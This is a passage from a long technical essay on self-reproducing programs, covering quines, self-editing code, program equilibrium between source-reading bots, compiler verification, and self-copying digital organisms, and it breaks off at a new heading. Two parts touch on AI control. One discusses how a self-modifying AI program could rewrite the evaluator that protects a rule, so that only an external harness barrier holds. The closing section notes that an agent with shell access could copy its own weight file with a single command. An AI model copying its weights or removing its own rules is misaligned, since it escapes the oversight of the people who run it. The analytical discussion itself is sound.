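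Von Neumann suggested including heritable mutation in the definition of self-reproduction so that it would exclude growing crystals, which also multiply. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), researchers concentrated for years on the narrower aspects that Langton emphasised, and have now returned to von Neumann's broader view.

*Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) tests a pattern by changing its machine and its code separately. The first test replaces the parent's machine and checks whether the offspring still have the original one. The paper measures the amount of self-reproduction by the complexity of the simplest replacement that still produces such offspring. Suppose the automaton's rule copies any code that has a machine cell next to it and builds the offspring's machine from that code. A single cell can then replace even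 a large machine, so the amount of self-reproduction is close to zero and the rule does nearly all the copying and building. The second test changes the code at random. If the rule copies code only when the machine next to it matches, a random change destroys the match and there are no offspring, so the code is not heritable.

### Lines of descent that improve or repeat

The following program stores a number as well as a template:

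`n=0;s='n=%d;s=%r;print(s%%(n+1,s))';print(s%(n+1,s))`

The program prints a copy of itself with `n=1` in place of `n=0`. That copy prints one with `n=2`, and so on. Every generation can produce the next, but no two have the same source.

The number could also control what the program does. John Myhill's *The abstract theory of self-reproduction* (1964) is about machines whose offspring improve on their parents, and later work such as *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* still refers to it. The counting program could produce such offspring by using Gödel's result that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Generation n would search for proofs in a system Tₙ, and each new system would be the previous one plus the axiom that the previous one is consistent. If T₀ proves only true statements, every generation can prove everything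 its parent could, plus at least one statement that its parent could not.

Zhang and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it meets a given objective. A program therefore cannot reliably pick out improved successors from all possible ones. The line of theorem-proving programs doesn't need to do this, because each generation makes the same kind of change, and a single argument covers every generation.

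Case (1974), in *Periodicity in generations of automata*, studied lines of descent that repeat after a fixed number of generations. The counting program becomes one of these if it counts in threes:

`n=0;s='n=%d;s=%r;print(s%%((n+1)%%3,s))';print(s%((n+1)%3,s))`

Here `n` cycles through 0, 1 and 2, so the fourth program is identical to the first. An ordinary quine has a period of one.

For a period of two, there is a version of the recursion theorem for pairs of programs, which Gladychev (2019), in *Computer Viruses*, calls the double recursion theorem. For any computable functions f and g there are programs e₁ and e₂ such that, for every input x,

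run(e₁, x) = f(e₁, e₂, x)

run(e₂, x) = g(e₁, e₂, x)

If f returns e₂ and g returns e₁, each program prints the other. A single quine in both roles would also satisfy these equations, so the period is exactly two only if the programs differ, for example by containing different comments.

### Copies with different text and the same behaviour

In the counting program, both the source and the behaviour change in every generation. If the programs take no input and their behaviour stays the same, the source can change only once. If p prints p′ and the two are functionally equivalent, then p′ also prints p′, so p′ is a quine and the source never changes again. For the source to keep changing while the behaviour stays the same, the programs need input, as in the earlier program that lets the user choose the last character of the copy.

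A computer virus receives input in the form of the other programs on the computer. Gladychev quotes a definition of viruses that Guillaume Bonfante and his colleagues published in 2006. Let join be a computable function that makes one program out of two. A program v is a virus with respect to join if, for every program p and every further input x,

run(v, p, x) = run(join(v, p), x)

The text of join(v, p) depends on p and can differ from v, but running it has the same effect as running v with p as an input.

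Gladychev objects to treating join(v, p) as the infected version of p. If p deletes every file and the infected program runs p's instructions first, the virus has nothing left to infect, so the infected program does not do what v does. The definition is also very broad. If join is the function fix from the s-m-n theorem, the equation is the theorem, so every program satisfies it, including programs that copy nothing. The definition describes precisely how two programs can differ in text and share behaviour, but reproduction must be required separately.

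### A program that edits its own source

By the recursion theorem, a program can apply any computable edit to its whole source and print the result. This one changes a payload:

`s='s=%r;n=1;print((s%%s).replace("n=1","n=2"))';n=1;print((s%s).replace("n=1","n=2"))`

The instruction `replace` turns all four occurrences of `n=1` in the source into `n=2`. The output is

`s='s=%r;n=2;print((s%%s).replace("n=2","n=2"))';n=2;print((s%s).replace("n=2","n=2"))`

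Replacing `n=2` with itself has no effect, so this second program is a quine.

Zhang and colleagues give a general model of programs that edit themselves, which they developed to study when AI systems can keep improving themselves. The source of a program e is a description followed by a body:

e = φ(H) H

The body H has three parts. A kernel reads the description, a block of parameters controls the editing, and the rest is payload. Each generation goes through the same steps:

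1. The kernel expands φ(H) into H and puts the two together, which gives the complete source.
2. It simulates this source for at most T steps. Without a limit, the simulation might never end.
3. An evaluator, V, assesses the record of the simulation.
4. A modifier, M, takes the assessment and the source and produces the source of the successor, which then runs.

The parameters specify V, M and T, as well as the place in the body where execution starts.

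The persistence lemma covers edits that leave the kernel unchanged. Such an edit may change the payload, or replace V, M or T with others that always finish. If the program then generates a new description from the edited body, its successor is a program of the same kind, because the unchanged kernel expands the new description into the new body, and the description and body together form the new source. The recursion theorem is needed only to obtain the first program, and every later one inherits its ability to read itself.

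If the program edited the body but kept the old description, the kernel would rebuild the old body in the next generation. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the body first and then update the description to match, whereas von Neumann's mutations start in the description and reach the body when A builds the offspring.

### Replacing the kernel

A bad edit to the kernel can do the same harm as damage to von Neumann's A, B or C. Zhang and colleagues replace it in three steps, each of which produces a new generation:

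1. **Install.** The program writes the new kernel into its successor's payload, where it is only stored text. The old kernel is still in charge, and the new description covers the addition.
2. **Delegate.** The next edit changes the parameter that determines where execution starts, so that the following generation starts with the new kernel. The old one is still in the source but no longer runs.
3. **Rewrite.** The new kernel overwrites the old one.

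The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It can replace its own engine, but it hands over control only once the replacement is ready.

The lemma is supposed to hold for every candidate kernel, with every program along the way still able to read and edit itself. That is true only if the new kernel works. The new kernel does all the reading and editing after the second step, so if it had a misspelt instruction, the sequence of programs would stop before the third step. The persistence lemma does not cover this case, because it assumes that the kernel in use stays the same.

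They acknowledge that a program in their model could also print a successor with a different kernel in a single step, because each successor starts from a finished source. The longer route is more useful for a program that overwrites itself in memory as it runs, because a half-replaced kernel would have to complete its own replacement.

### Whether the two-part layout is necessary

Zhang and colleagues also claim that a finite program capable of complete self-modification must have a body, a description of the whole body, and an interpreter that expands the description. By complete self-modification they mean that the program can write any text at any place in its source, leave everything else unchanged, and still have the same ability afterwards. They make two assumptions:

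- **Self-containment.** Nothing outside the program supplies it with any part of its source.
- **Directedness.** The program itself computes every edit from its source and any inputs it receives. This excludes random mutations and edits by outsiders, but not rewards from outside.

No program meets their definition as written, because a program that overwrites its whole source with spaces cannot edit anything afterwards. The claim is more interesting if we consider only edits that leave the program working.

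The proof begins with an edit that changes nothing. The successor is then identical to the program, and Zhang and colleagues infer that the program must be able to output its complete source. This follows if the program has to print every successor in full, as in their model. But a program can also edit its text in place:

`f=open(__file__,"r+");f.seek(int(input()));f.write(input())`

This Python program asks for a position and a text, then writes the text over whatever is at that position in its own file and leaves the rest untouched. If the user enters an empty text, the file doesn't change, even though the program has no description of itself and never prints any of its source.

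This program is self-contained even though the file preserves the text that the program doesn't change. Self-containment only rules out supplying the program with its source, and this program never reads the file. The proof therefore needs a third assumption, that the program must output each successor in full.

The next step of the proof starts from the fact that a finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself along with anything else. A program that can print its source must therefore expand a shorter stored text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it must have the layout φ(H) H, with a separate body and a description of all of it. The executed form of the quine is a counterexample:

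`s='print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)`

The program's stored text is also its working code, so a payload appears only once. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that a self-referential system must duplicate the code for every new function. One could defend the theorem by counting the stored text as both description and body, but the program would still lack the layout their definition requires.

If a program must print each successor in full, can leave its source unchanged in a successor, and receives none of its source from outside, it must be able to compute its own source. It does not have to store a separate description of its whole body.

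Zhang and colleagues recognise that their conclusion may not hold for a program that gets its source from outside or changes at random. But they wrongly equate random change with the range below von Neumann's critical complexity, where machines only produce simpler machines. Von Neumann's example of a heritable mutation is a random change to the description of D in a machine that can already reproduce, and Zhang and colleagues themselves explain how such mutations can lead to evolution.

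### Rules inside a rewritable source

Zhang and colleagues also state a completeness theorem that any program in their model can reach every possible source text through a finite series of its own edits. They conclude that no rule written inside the source is permanent. Even if the evaluator rejects any edit that removes the rule, the program could rewrite the evaluator first, because it is also part of the source. Only a barrier outside the program, where it cannot write, could guarantee that the rule survives. For AI agents, they would put this barrier in the harness, the ordinary code that runs the model as an agent. This works only if the agent cannot edit that code.

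The conclusion assumes that the program can write to every part of its source, that nothing outside restricts it, and that the modifier can be chosen freely. But the paper defines a program's successor as whatever its stored V and M produce, so every program has exactly one line of descent. If M returns the source unchanged, the program never reaches any text but its own. The completeness theorem is therefore false as stated, although for any target text, someone could write a modifier that leads to it.

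A rule in the source can persist through every generation. The counting program has infinitely many different descendants, and all of them contain the same `print` instruction. If someone adds the comment `#keep` to its template, every descendant will contain it too.

The corollary shows that merely being in the source does not protect a rule. Whether the program ever erases the rule depends on the modifier, and no general procedure can determine this from the source. A program could simulate some other computation for one more step in each generation and erase the rule if that computation halts. Predicting whether the program will erase the rule would then require solving the halting problem.

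### Recovering the original

Some edits destroy the information needed to undo them. For example, the program that changes `n=1` to `n=2` would have output the same quine if all four occurrences of `n=1` had been `n=7`, so it is impossible to tell from the quine's source which of the two programs produced it. The counting program loses no information, since setting `n` back to 0 recovers the first generation.

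To recover its original, a changed program has to store whatever distinguishes that original from the other programs that could have led to the same version. This need not be a complete second copy:

`n=1;o=1;s='n=%d;o=%d;s=%r;print(s%%(int(input()or o),o,s))';print(s%(int(input()or o),o,s))`

If the user types `5`, the program prints a version with `n=5`, which works the same way. Pressing Enter alone prints the original, however many versions have come in between, because `o` is always 1. The program needs input to determine which of the two it prints. All versions share the template, so each stores only one extra number, `o`, to reproduce the original.

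A random payload takes more space. If the original contains 998 random digits, a later version with a different number almost always needs about 500 characters to store the old digits. In general, if a changed program x can print its original q on request, then K(q), the length of the shortest program that prints q, is at most the length of x plus the few characters needed for the request. Storing only the original takes a fixed amount of space, whereas a record of every ancestor normally grows with each generation.

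The same applies when a program changes its kernel. After the second of the three steps, the old kernel is still in the source, and changing one parameter would make it active again. The third step overwrites the old kernel, so a program that must be able to restore its original has to skip that step or first store enough information to rebuild the old kernel.

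## Recognising a copy by its text or by its behaviour

A program that can rebuild its own source can also compare that source with other texts. Since the 1980s, game theorists have used this ability to study games in which programs play on people's behalf and can read each other's source.

### Cooperation between identical programs

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two strangers can either defect, which adds 1 to their own payoff, or cooperate, which adds 3 to the other's.

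| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| You defect | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Players who care only about their own payoff therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

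Now suppose that each player submits a program instead of choosing directly. Each program receives the other's source as input and prints `C` to cooperate or `D` to defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Howard and McAfee with a program that cooperates if and only if the opponent's source is identical to its own. In Python it could be

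`s='s=%r;print("DC"[input()==s%%s])';print("DC"[input()==s%s])`

The expression `s%s` rebuilds the whole source, as in the 31-character quine, and the program compares the result with its input. Python treats a false comparison as 0 and a true one as 1, so the square brackets select `D` for false and `C` for true. Apart from the symbols it prints, this is the program that Jones described as recognising its own text.

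If both players submit these 61 characters, each program's input matches its own source, so both print `C` and the players get 3 each. If one player submits any other text, the other's program prints `D`, and the player who switched gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The pair of programs is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs.

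There are many other program equilibria. Two programs that always defect form one. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview from February 2026 with a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a lopsided example in which one program always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. The players get 1.8 and 3.4 on average. The player with 1.8 has no reason to switch, because the other program would defect against any new text. (By the double recursion theorem, two different programs can each rebuild the other's source and check for it.)

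### What one added space does

Suppose that one player types a space after the semicolon in the code part:

`s='s=%r;print("DC"[input()==s%%s])'; print("DC"[input()==s%s])`

The new program is functionally equivalent to the original. It still prints `C` for the 61-character text and `D` for everything else. But the original receives 62 characters, finds no match and defects. The player who added the space gets 0 and the other gets 4. Two copies of the new program don't cooperate either, since each compares its 62-character input with the 61-character text.

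Renaming `s` as `t` throughout, by contrast, produces a program that rebuilds its own new text. Two copies of this program cooperate, but it no longer recognises the original, and both defect when they meet.

Players who can talk beforehand can agree on an exact text. Oesterheld objects that people who write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, are very unlikely to produce identical text. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues reject this as brittle because somebody has to decide in advance who belongs on it. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched the opponent's source for particular words. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

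Comparing behaviour would avoid these problems, but no procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are functionally equivalent. A player only needs to know what the opponent prints when given the player's own source. No procedure can decide that for every opponent either, but a program can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate if it finds one.

### Cooperation by proof

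Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. FairBot needs its own source to state what it is trying to prove, and it gets that source in the same way as a quine. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe how programs run. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

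It is harder to see what happens when two FairBots meet. Each has to prove something about the other's search for a proof about itself, which looks like an endless circle. Mutual defection would also seem to fit their rules, with neither finding a proof. Löb's theorem settles the matter. Write □A for the statement that a proof of A exists. For any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the theorem says:

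If the system can prove □A → A, then it can prove A.

The formula □A → A means "if the system can prove A, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can prove this formula only when it can also prove A itself, even though the formula means only that a proof of A in the system would be correct. If A is the false statement 0 = 1, the formula means that the system cannot prove 0 = 1, which is to say that it is consistent. A consistent system cannot prove 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result.

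Take two FairBots, F₁ and F₂, with different sources. Let A be the statement "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B the statement "F₂ cooperates with F₁". Peano arithmetic can prove each of the following:

1. □A → B and □B → A. This follows from reading the two programs, because each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. If □A and □B are both true, then A and B are both true. This combines the two parts of step 1.
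3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of two statements together gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

Proofs of A and B therefore exist, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument depends on the rule the programs follow, so differences in spacing and variable names don't matter. The FairBots can even be written in different programming languages. They can also use different formal systems, provided that both can prove everything provable in some common system strong enough for the argument.

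The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program looks for a proof that its opponent defects, and defects if it finds one, then both will defect, by the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

Oesterheld described a variant that doesn't need Löb's theorem when a program meets its own copy. The program searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an identical program, both halves of that sentence have the same meaning, so the proof is immediate. He said the proof is still fairly easy if the opponent differs only in its spacing or the order of its instructions.

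### What proof-based cooperation costs

FairBot as described may search forever, so a usable version must stop after checking all proofs up to some length N. Barasz and colleagues point out that two such programs still cooperate if N is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. According to Oesterheld, Andrew Critch later showed that the two programs' limits need not be equal. But the number of candidate texts grows exponentially with N. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹⁷ texts of up to 100 printable ASCII characters, and a proof about two programs would be far longer. A cleverer search could skip most of these texts, but Barasz and colleagues concede that their programs are often very far from efficient.

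FairBot also defects against some programs that would have cooperated, because there may be no proof that they cooperate or it may not find one within its limit. It can work despite undecidability because it only has to defect when it finds no proof, and doesn't have to predict every opponent correctly.

Another drawback is that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

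PrudentBot's second test requires a stronger formal system than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore adds that assumption as an axiom.

Oesterheld found the test somewhat makeshift. To exploit an opponent safely, a player needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected. How the opponent treats a third program is only indirect evidence of this. Yet Barasz and colleagues proved that some test with a third program is unavoidable for programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents. Without one, such a program that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with unconditional cooperators.

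### Cooperation by simulation

A program could also run its opponent and copy the result. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever prints anything. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent with its own source as input and copies the result.

When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without running another simulation. Every program further up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 99 if ε is 1%. A smaller ε makes the programs slower but harder to exploit. An opponent that always defects gets 1 + 3ε on average. If ε is below two thirds, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

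These simulating programs respond only to what the opponent does, so they ignore differences in its text. They also cooperate with Oesterheld's proof-based variant, which has to prove that the simulating program will cooperate if the variant does. The proof is easy because the simulating program either cooperates without simulating its opponent or copies the opponent's cooperation.

The method fails with three players because each program must simulate two others. If ε is 1%, every program starts 1.98 new simulations on average, so simulations start faster than they finish. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by giving every simulation the same list of random numbers. Each program stops and answers if the first number on the list is below ε, and otherwise removes that number and passes on the rest. All the simulations then stop at the same depth. The results are simple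 if the players share a public source of random numbers. If each player has only a private source, two players may simulate different behaviour by the third, so they may fail to punish a defection together.

Most work after the identical-source program has tried to make cooperation robust, but Oesterheld told AXRP that nobody has properly defined "robust". Researchers agree that a harmless change to a program should not end cooperation, but they have no general account of which changes are harmless. He also has mixed feelings about the large number of equilibria. Game theorists often welcome having so many, but many of them are very bad for some players. He suggested studying programs that see only part of each other's source, which he expects to be more common in practice and which may leave fewer equilibria.

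### Whether a printout proves that a program is unmodified

The rules of these games give the programs each other's source. Outside the games, someone who wants to know what is running on a device may have to query the device itself. If it is supposed to contain a quine q, the obvious test is to run the program and compare its output with q. Passing proves little, because infinitely many other programs also print q. The 95-character program that stores the 31-character quine in hexadecimal would pass the test for that quine, and a longer program could print q and do something else as well.

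Compilers raise the same problem on a larger scale, because many compilers compile their own source. In his 1984 lecture, Thompson showed that a modified compiler can pass its modification on to new versions of itself even when their source does not contain it.

### Diverse double-compiling

*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to check a compiler using a second one. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a few sentences in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the conditions under which it works and tested it.

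Let A be the executable of the compiler under suspicion, S the source that supposedly produced it, and T another compiler for the same language. If A really comes from S, the results are as follows:

| Step | Compile S with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | A |
| Stage 1 | T | an executable that behaves like A but has different contents |
| Stage 2 | the result of stage 1 | A |

The preliminary check shows that A can reproduce itself, but not that A is unmodified, because a modified compiler that reproduces its modification would also pass.

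The result of stage 1 normally differs from A, just as two compilers turn the same C quine into different executables. But both should do what S specifies. Given the same input they should therefore produce the same output, and in stage 2 that input is S. The tester compares the stage 2 result with A bit by bit. A itself plays no part in either stage, so a modification in A cannot influence the outcome. (Wheeler's paper says in one place that the stage 1 result must match as well, which he has since corrected as a misprint.)

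The method compares how two compilers behave on a single input. An exact comparison of two files is enough for this, so there is no need to determine whether the compilers are functionally equivalent.

It rests on four assumptions:

- The tester has genuine copies of A and S, and neither T nor the computers and programs used for the test contain a modification that would affect the result in the same way as one in A. T may be malicious in other respects.
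- T gives every construct used in S the meaning that S relies on.
- All settings that affect the output are the same in stage 2 as in the preliminary check.
- The compiler that S describes is deterministic, which means that it always produces the same output from the same input. T doesn't have to be.

If the files differ, either A does not correspond to S or one of the assumptions is false. If they match, A corresponds to S, but S may still contain something unwelcome. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of an update to Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 that quietly added data-collecting instructions to the programs it compiled. The method would not normally detect that. After a match, people can examine the source, which is far easier than examining the machine code.

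The tester uses T to check A rather than replace it because T may be slow or lack features, and because relying on T alone would only move the risk to a different compiler. With both compilers in use, an attacker has to modify A and every compiler that testers use to check it, and the testers can choose those compilers after the attack.

Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), extends the method to compilers built by a different compiler, their parent. For these compilers, stage 1 compiles the parent's source. The dissertation gives a formal proof and reports tests on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, maliciously corrupted LISP compiler.

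The developers of GNU Mes later applied the method to their C compiler, which is intended as a trustworthy starting point for building other software. They started from three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical results every time. Wheeler considers this real but limited evidence, because versions of the same compiler could share a modification and the three systems have many components in common.

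### A device with no spare memory

A second compiler does not help when the verifier cannot read a device's memory and can only send it data and observe its output. In their unrefereed talk notes, *Alien vs. Quine, The Vanishing Circuit*, Gratzer and Naccache try to leave a modified program no room to store the original. They published an article under the shorter title *Alien vs. Quine* (2007).

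Their example is a slightly altered version of a common Motorola processor with 256 bytes of memory. Two bytes serve for input and output. The verifier proceeds in three steps:

1. Install a 19-byte program that can store incoming bytes in memory or print the entire memory, and restart the device.
2. Send 235 random bytes, which fill all the remaining memory.
3. Tell the device to print everything, and compare the output with the expected 256 bytes.

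Gratzer and Naccache call the program a quine, although it takes input and reads its own code from memory, which the usual rules forbid.

Random data almost never has a description much shorter than itself, so a modified program needs nearly 235 bytes to reproduce the 235 bytes of data. That leaves about 19 bytes for its own instructions and whatever it needs to print the 19 bytes of the original. The data has to be unpredictable because otherwise a program could calculate it when asked and use the space for something else.

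This makes cheating difficult, but Gratzer and Naccache could only conjecture, not prove, that no other 19-byte program passes. To show why a proof is hard, they add to the program a harmless two-byte instruction that tests a byte of memory and has the code 61. They then replace it with an instruction that adds 1 to a byte of memory and has the code 60, and point it at its own location. When the device receives the command to print, this instruction changes its own code from 60 to 61 before the printing starts. The output is therefore identical to that of the unmodified program, and the modified program needs no extra memory.

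They do have a proof for a version in which the verifier also counts the processor's clock cycles. The program's first instruction reads the input byte in three cycles, and the second copies it to the output in four. The device keeps its memory when switched off, so the verifier can restart it, cut the power after seven cycles and see what has changed. Any instruction that changes memory takes at least four cycles, so only one byte can change in that time. If the output byte has changed, the program cannot also have altered itself.

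Gratzer and Naccache repeat this with chosen inputs and then allow 14 cycles, which rules out every alternative for the first four instructions. Together these instructions print the byte at any address the verifier sends. The verifier uses them to read the rest of the ten-byte program, which is a loop that prints the first 256 bytes of memory. The printout then proves what the memory contains.

The check can detect a modified program but cannot always remove it, since the program might block anything new from entering the device. Gratzer and Naccache state only one assumption, that the verifier knows the hardware's true specifications. A hidden memory chip or a concealed connection to another computer would violate this assumption and let a modified program keep the original elsewhere and print it on request.

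## Copying by reading one's own code, in digital organisms and AI agents

The 19-byte program in Gratzer and Naccache's test prints itself by reading its own memory, which the usual rules for quines forbid. Where nobody enforces those rules, programs normally copy themselves this way. The Python program that prints its own file needs 35 characters:

`print(open(__file__).read(),end="")`

This file reader contains no separate description of itself, because its source file serves as one. Von Neumann preferred a stored description because a tape is easier to copy than a machine, but a program's source is as easy to copy as a tape.

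A program that reads its own file is not shorter than every quine. With a payload of k characters, the file reader has 35 + (k + 1) characters, as many as the executed form of the quine with the same payload. But the file reader copies any change that leaves its reading and printing intact, including a comment added at the end, which the 31-character quine would not copy. Von Neumann's distinction between a change to the machine and a change to its description disappears, because the machine and its description are the same text.

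A changed file reader that still works therefore prints its changed source, not the original. It can print the original only if someone kept a copy and the program reads that copy instead of its own file. The missing information then comes from the disk.

### Replicators from random bytes

Digital organisms are programs that copy themselves inside a computer's memory and compete there for space or running time. In Tierra, which Thomas Ray described in 1991, each program received running time and could read and change nearby memory. Ray started the system with a hand-written, self-copying program called the ancestor. Its descendants included "parasites", which depended on other programs to reproduce. Avida, a later system, worked similarly but gave extra running time to programs that performed additional calculations.

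Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, left out the ancestor and began with random bytes. Their population usually had 2¹⁷ programs, or 131,072, of 64 bytes each. They wrote the programs in BFF, an extension of the minimal language Brainfuck, in which a program reads and writes the same tape that holds its instructions. Ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions:

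| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` and `>` | move the read head one byte left or right |
| `{` and `}` | move the write head one byte left or right |
| `-` and `+` | subtract 1 from the byte at the read head, or add 1 |
| `.` | copy the byte at the read head to the write head |
| `,` | copy the byte at the write head to the read head |
| `[` and `]` | repeat the part in between until the byte at the read head is zero |

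The other bytes do nothing when the program reaches them. In each round, or epoch, programs meet in random pairs:

1. The system joins two programs into a tape of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the tape from the beginning, for at most 8,192 steps.
3. It cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the population.

Nothing in these steps rewards copying, and the number of programs never changes, so a program can spread only by overwriting others.

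One replicator that arose in this way begins with `[[{.>]-]` and ends with the same eight characters in reverse, `]-]>.{[[`. Its loop moves the write head left, copies one byte and moves the read head right. Because the heads move in opposite directions, the copy comes out backwards, but it is still correct because the program is a palindrome. The loop copies any byte on the tape, whether or not it is an instruction.

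To detect a takeover, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took the Shannon entropy of the population, which measures how unpredictable its bytes are one at a time, and subtracted its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of its shortest description) per byte. The difference is close to zero for random bytes and large for a population made up of copies of one program, because the copies can be described much more briefly than one would predict from their individual bytes. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they estimated it from the population's compressed size.

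By this measure, replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. To test whether replicators had been there from the start, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found a takeover in only three. When they put one working replicator into the random population, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. With no random mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings, about half the runs still ended in a takeover. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

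The first replicator may not last. In one run traced byte by byte, it appeared after about 2,350 epochs. Zero bytes then spread through the population, and a new family of replicators took over. A copying loop reproduces the bytes currently on the tape, so it keeps no record of its ancestors.

Whether replicators appear, and how they copy themselves, depends on the language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In runs that used the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor, the first replicators copied themselves by pushing values onto a stack. Later replicators, which used the Z80's instructions for copying blocks of memory, usually replaced them. No replicators appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, where the shortest one the team could write by hand took 60 bytes. Even a modified SUBLEQ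 with a 25-byte replicator produced none from random programs.

### What the interactions contribute

The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over. Many replicators never do, because one that comes second in a pair may be overwritten before it can run. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (July 2026), a team that partly overlaps with the 2024 one, separated the first appearance of a replicator from its spread.

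Their detector pairs a program with random bytes, runs the pair, gives the resulting copy a new random partner, and continues for five generations. It does this nine times. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reappear in the same positions in at least three of the nine trials. The test doesn't require an exact match because some replicators leave a few unused bytes uncopied. The number of generations is odd so that the test also detects replicators that reverse themselves with every copy.

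With this detector, Knierim and colleagues compared program interaction with simply generating random programs:

| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interaction in BFF | 5,000,000 |
| Random, with all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random, with the byte frequencies that BFF produces shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random, with half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
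| The same, with the byte 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The byte 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one program length apart, so that each byte goes to the same position in the copy. The last method needs about 53 times fewer programs than interaction does. (Knierim and colleagues put the advantage at about 25, which is the ratio if each interaction counts once, although it produces two programs to test.)

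Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to search for replicators. Their results support this, but the faster methods use knowledge that the random population lacks, such as which bytes are instructions. Interaction does well compared with methods that lack this knowledge. When they changed 1% of the bytes at a time, roughly as many as BFF does, and chose the new bytes uniformly, they had to test 440 million programs on average. With the best of their byte distributions, they had to test only about a million at the same rate of change.

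Replicators do need interaction to spread, because a program can overwrite another only if the two meet. In a further experiment, the team cancelled any interaction that built long copied strings out of shorter ones beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared but did not take over. The 2024 result therefore still describes what happens in BFF, but its explanation of how replicators first arise needs revising.

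These programs can arise by chance because they are so simple. Knierim and colleagues mention a copying program of four bytes, whereas a quine also has to contain a correct description of its code. Typing 31 random printable characters would produce the 31-character Python quine about once in 2 × 10⁶¹ attempts. The languages are too different for an exact comparison, but the copying programs are simpler largely because one instruction copies a byte from the program's own tape, so they don't need a description of their code.

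### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is harder to copy than a digital organism because it has no single source. It is built around a language model, a neural network that takes a text and produces a continuation. The rest is ordinary code and text.

| Part | What it is | When the agent can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes | if it has access to the file that holds them |
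| Inference code | the program that loads the weights and computes the model's output | if it has access to the machine that runs the model |
| Harness | the code that calls the model, carries out its commands and returns the results | if it can open files on the machine that runs the harness |
| Prompts | the instructions that the model receives with its task | whenever they are in the model's input |
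| Memory | notes, logs and earlier conversations | when the harness includes them in the input or lets the agent open them |

A model has no access to its weights when it answers a question. The weights determine how the model turns input into output, but they are not part of the input. If somebody asks for the first number in the weight file, the model can produce a plausible number but cannot look up the right one. It can repeat a prompt because it receives the prompt as text.

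An agent that can run commands on the machine that stores its weights can copy the weight file exactly with a single command, even if it can't state any of the weights. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes, but the command to copy it is no longer than the command to copy a small text file.

Many companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models over the internet. An agent built on such a closed model may have full access to its harness and memory but none to its weights. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, the agent may be able to read all five parts.

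### A language with an instruction for self-reference

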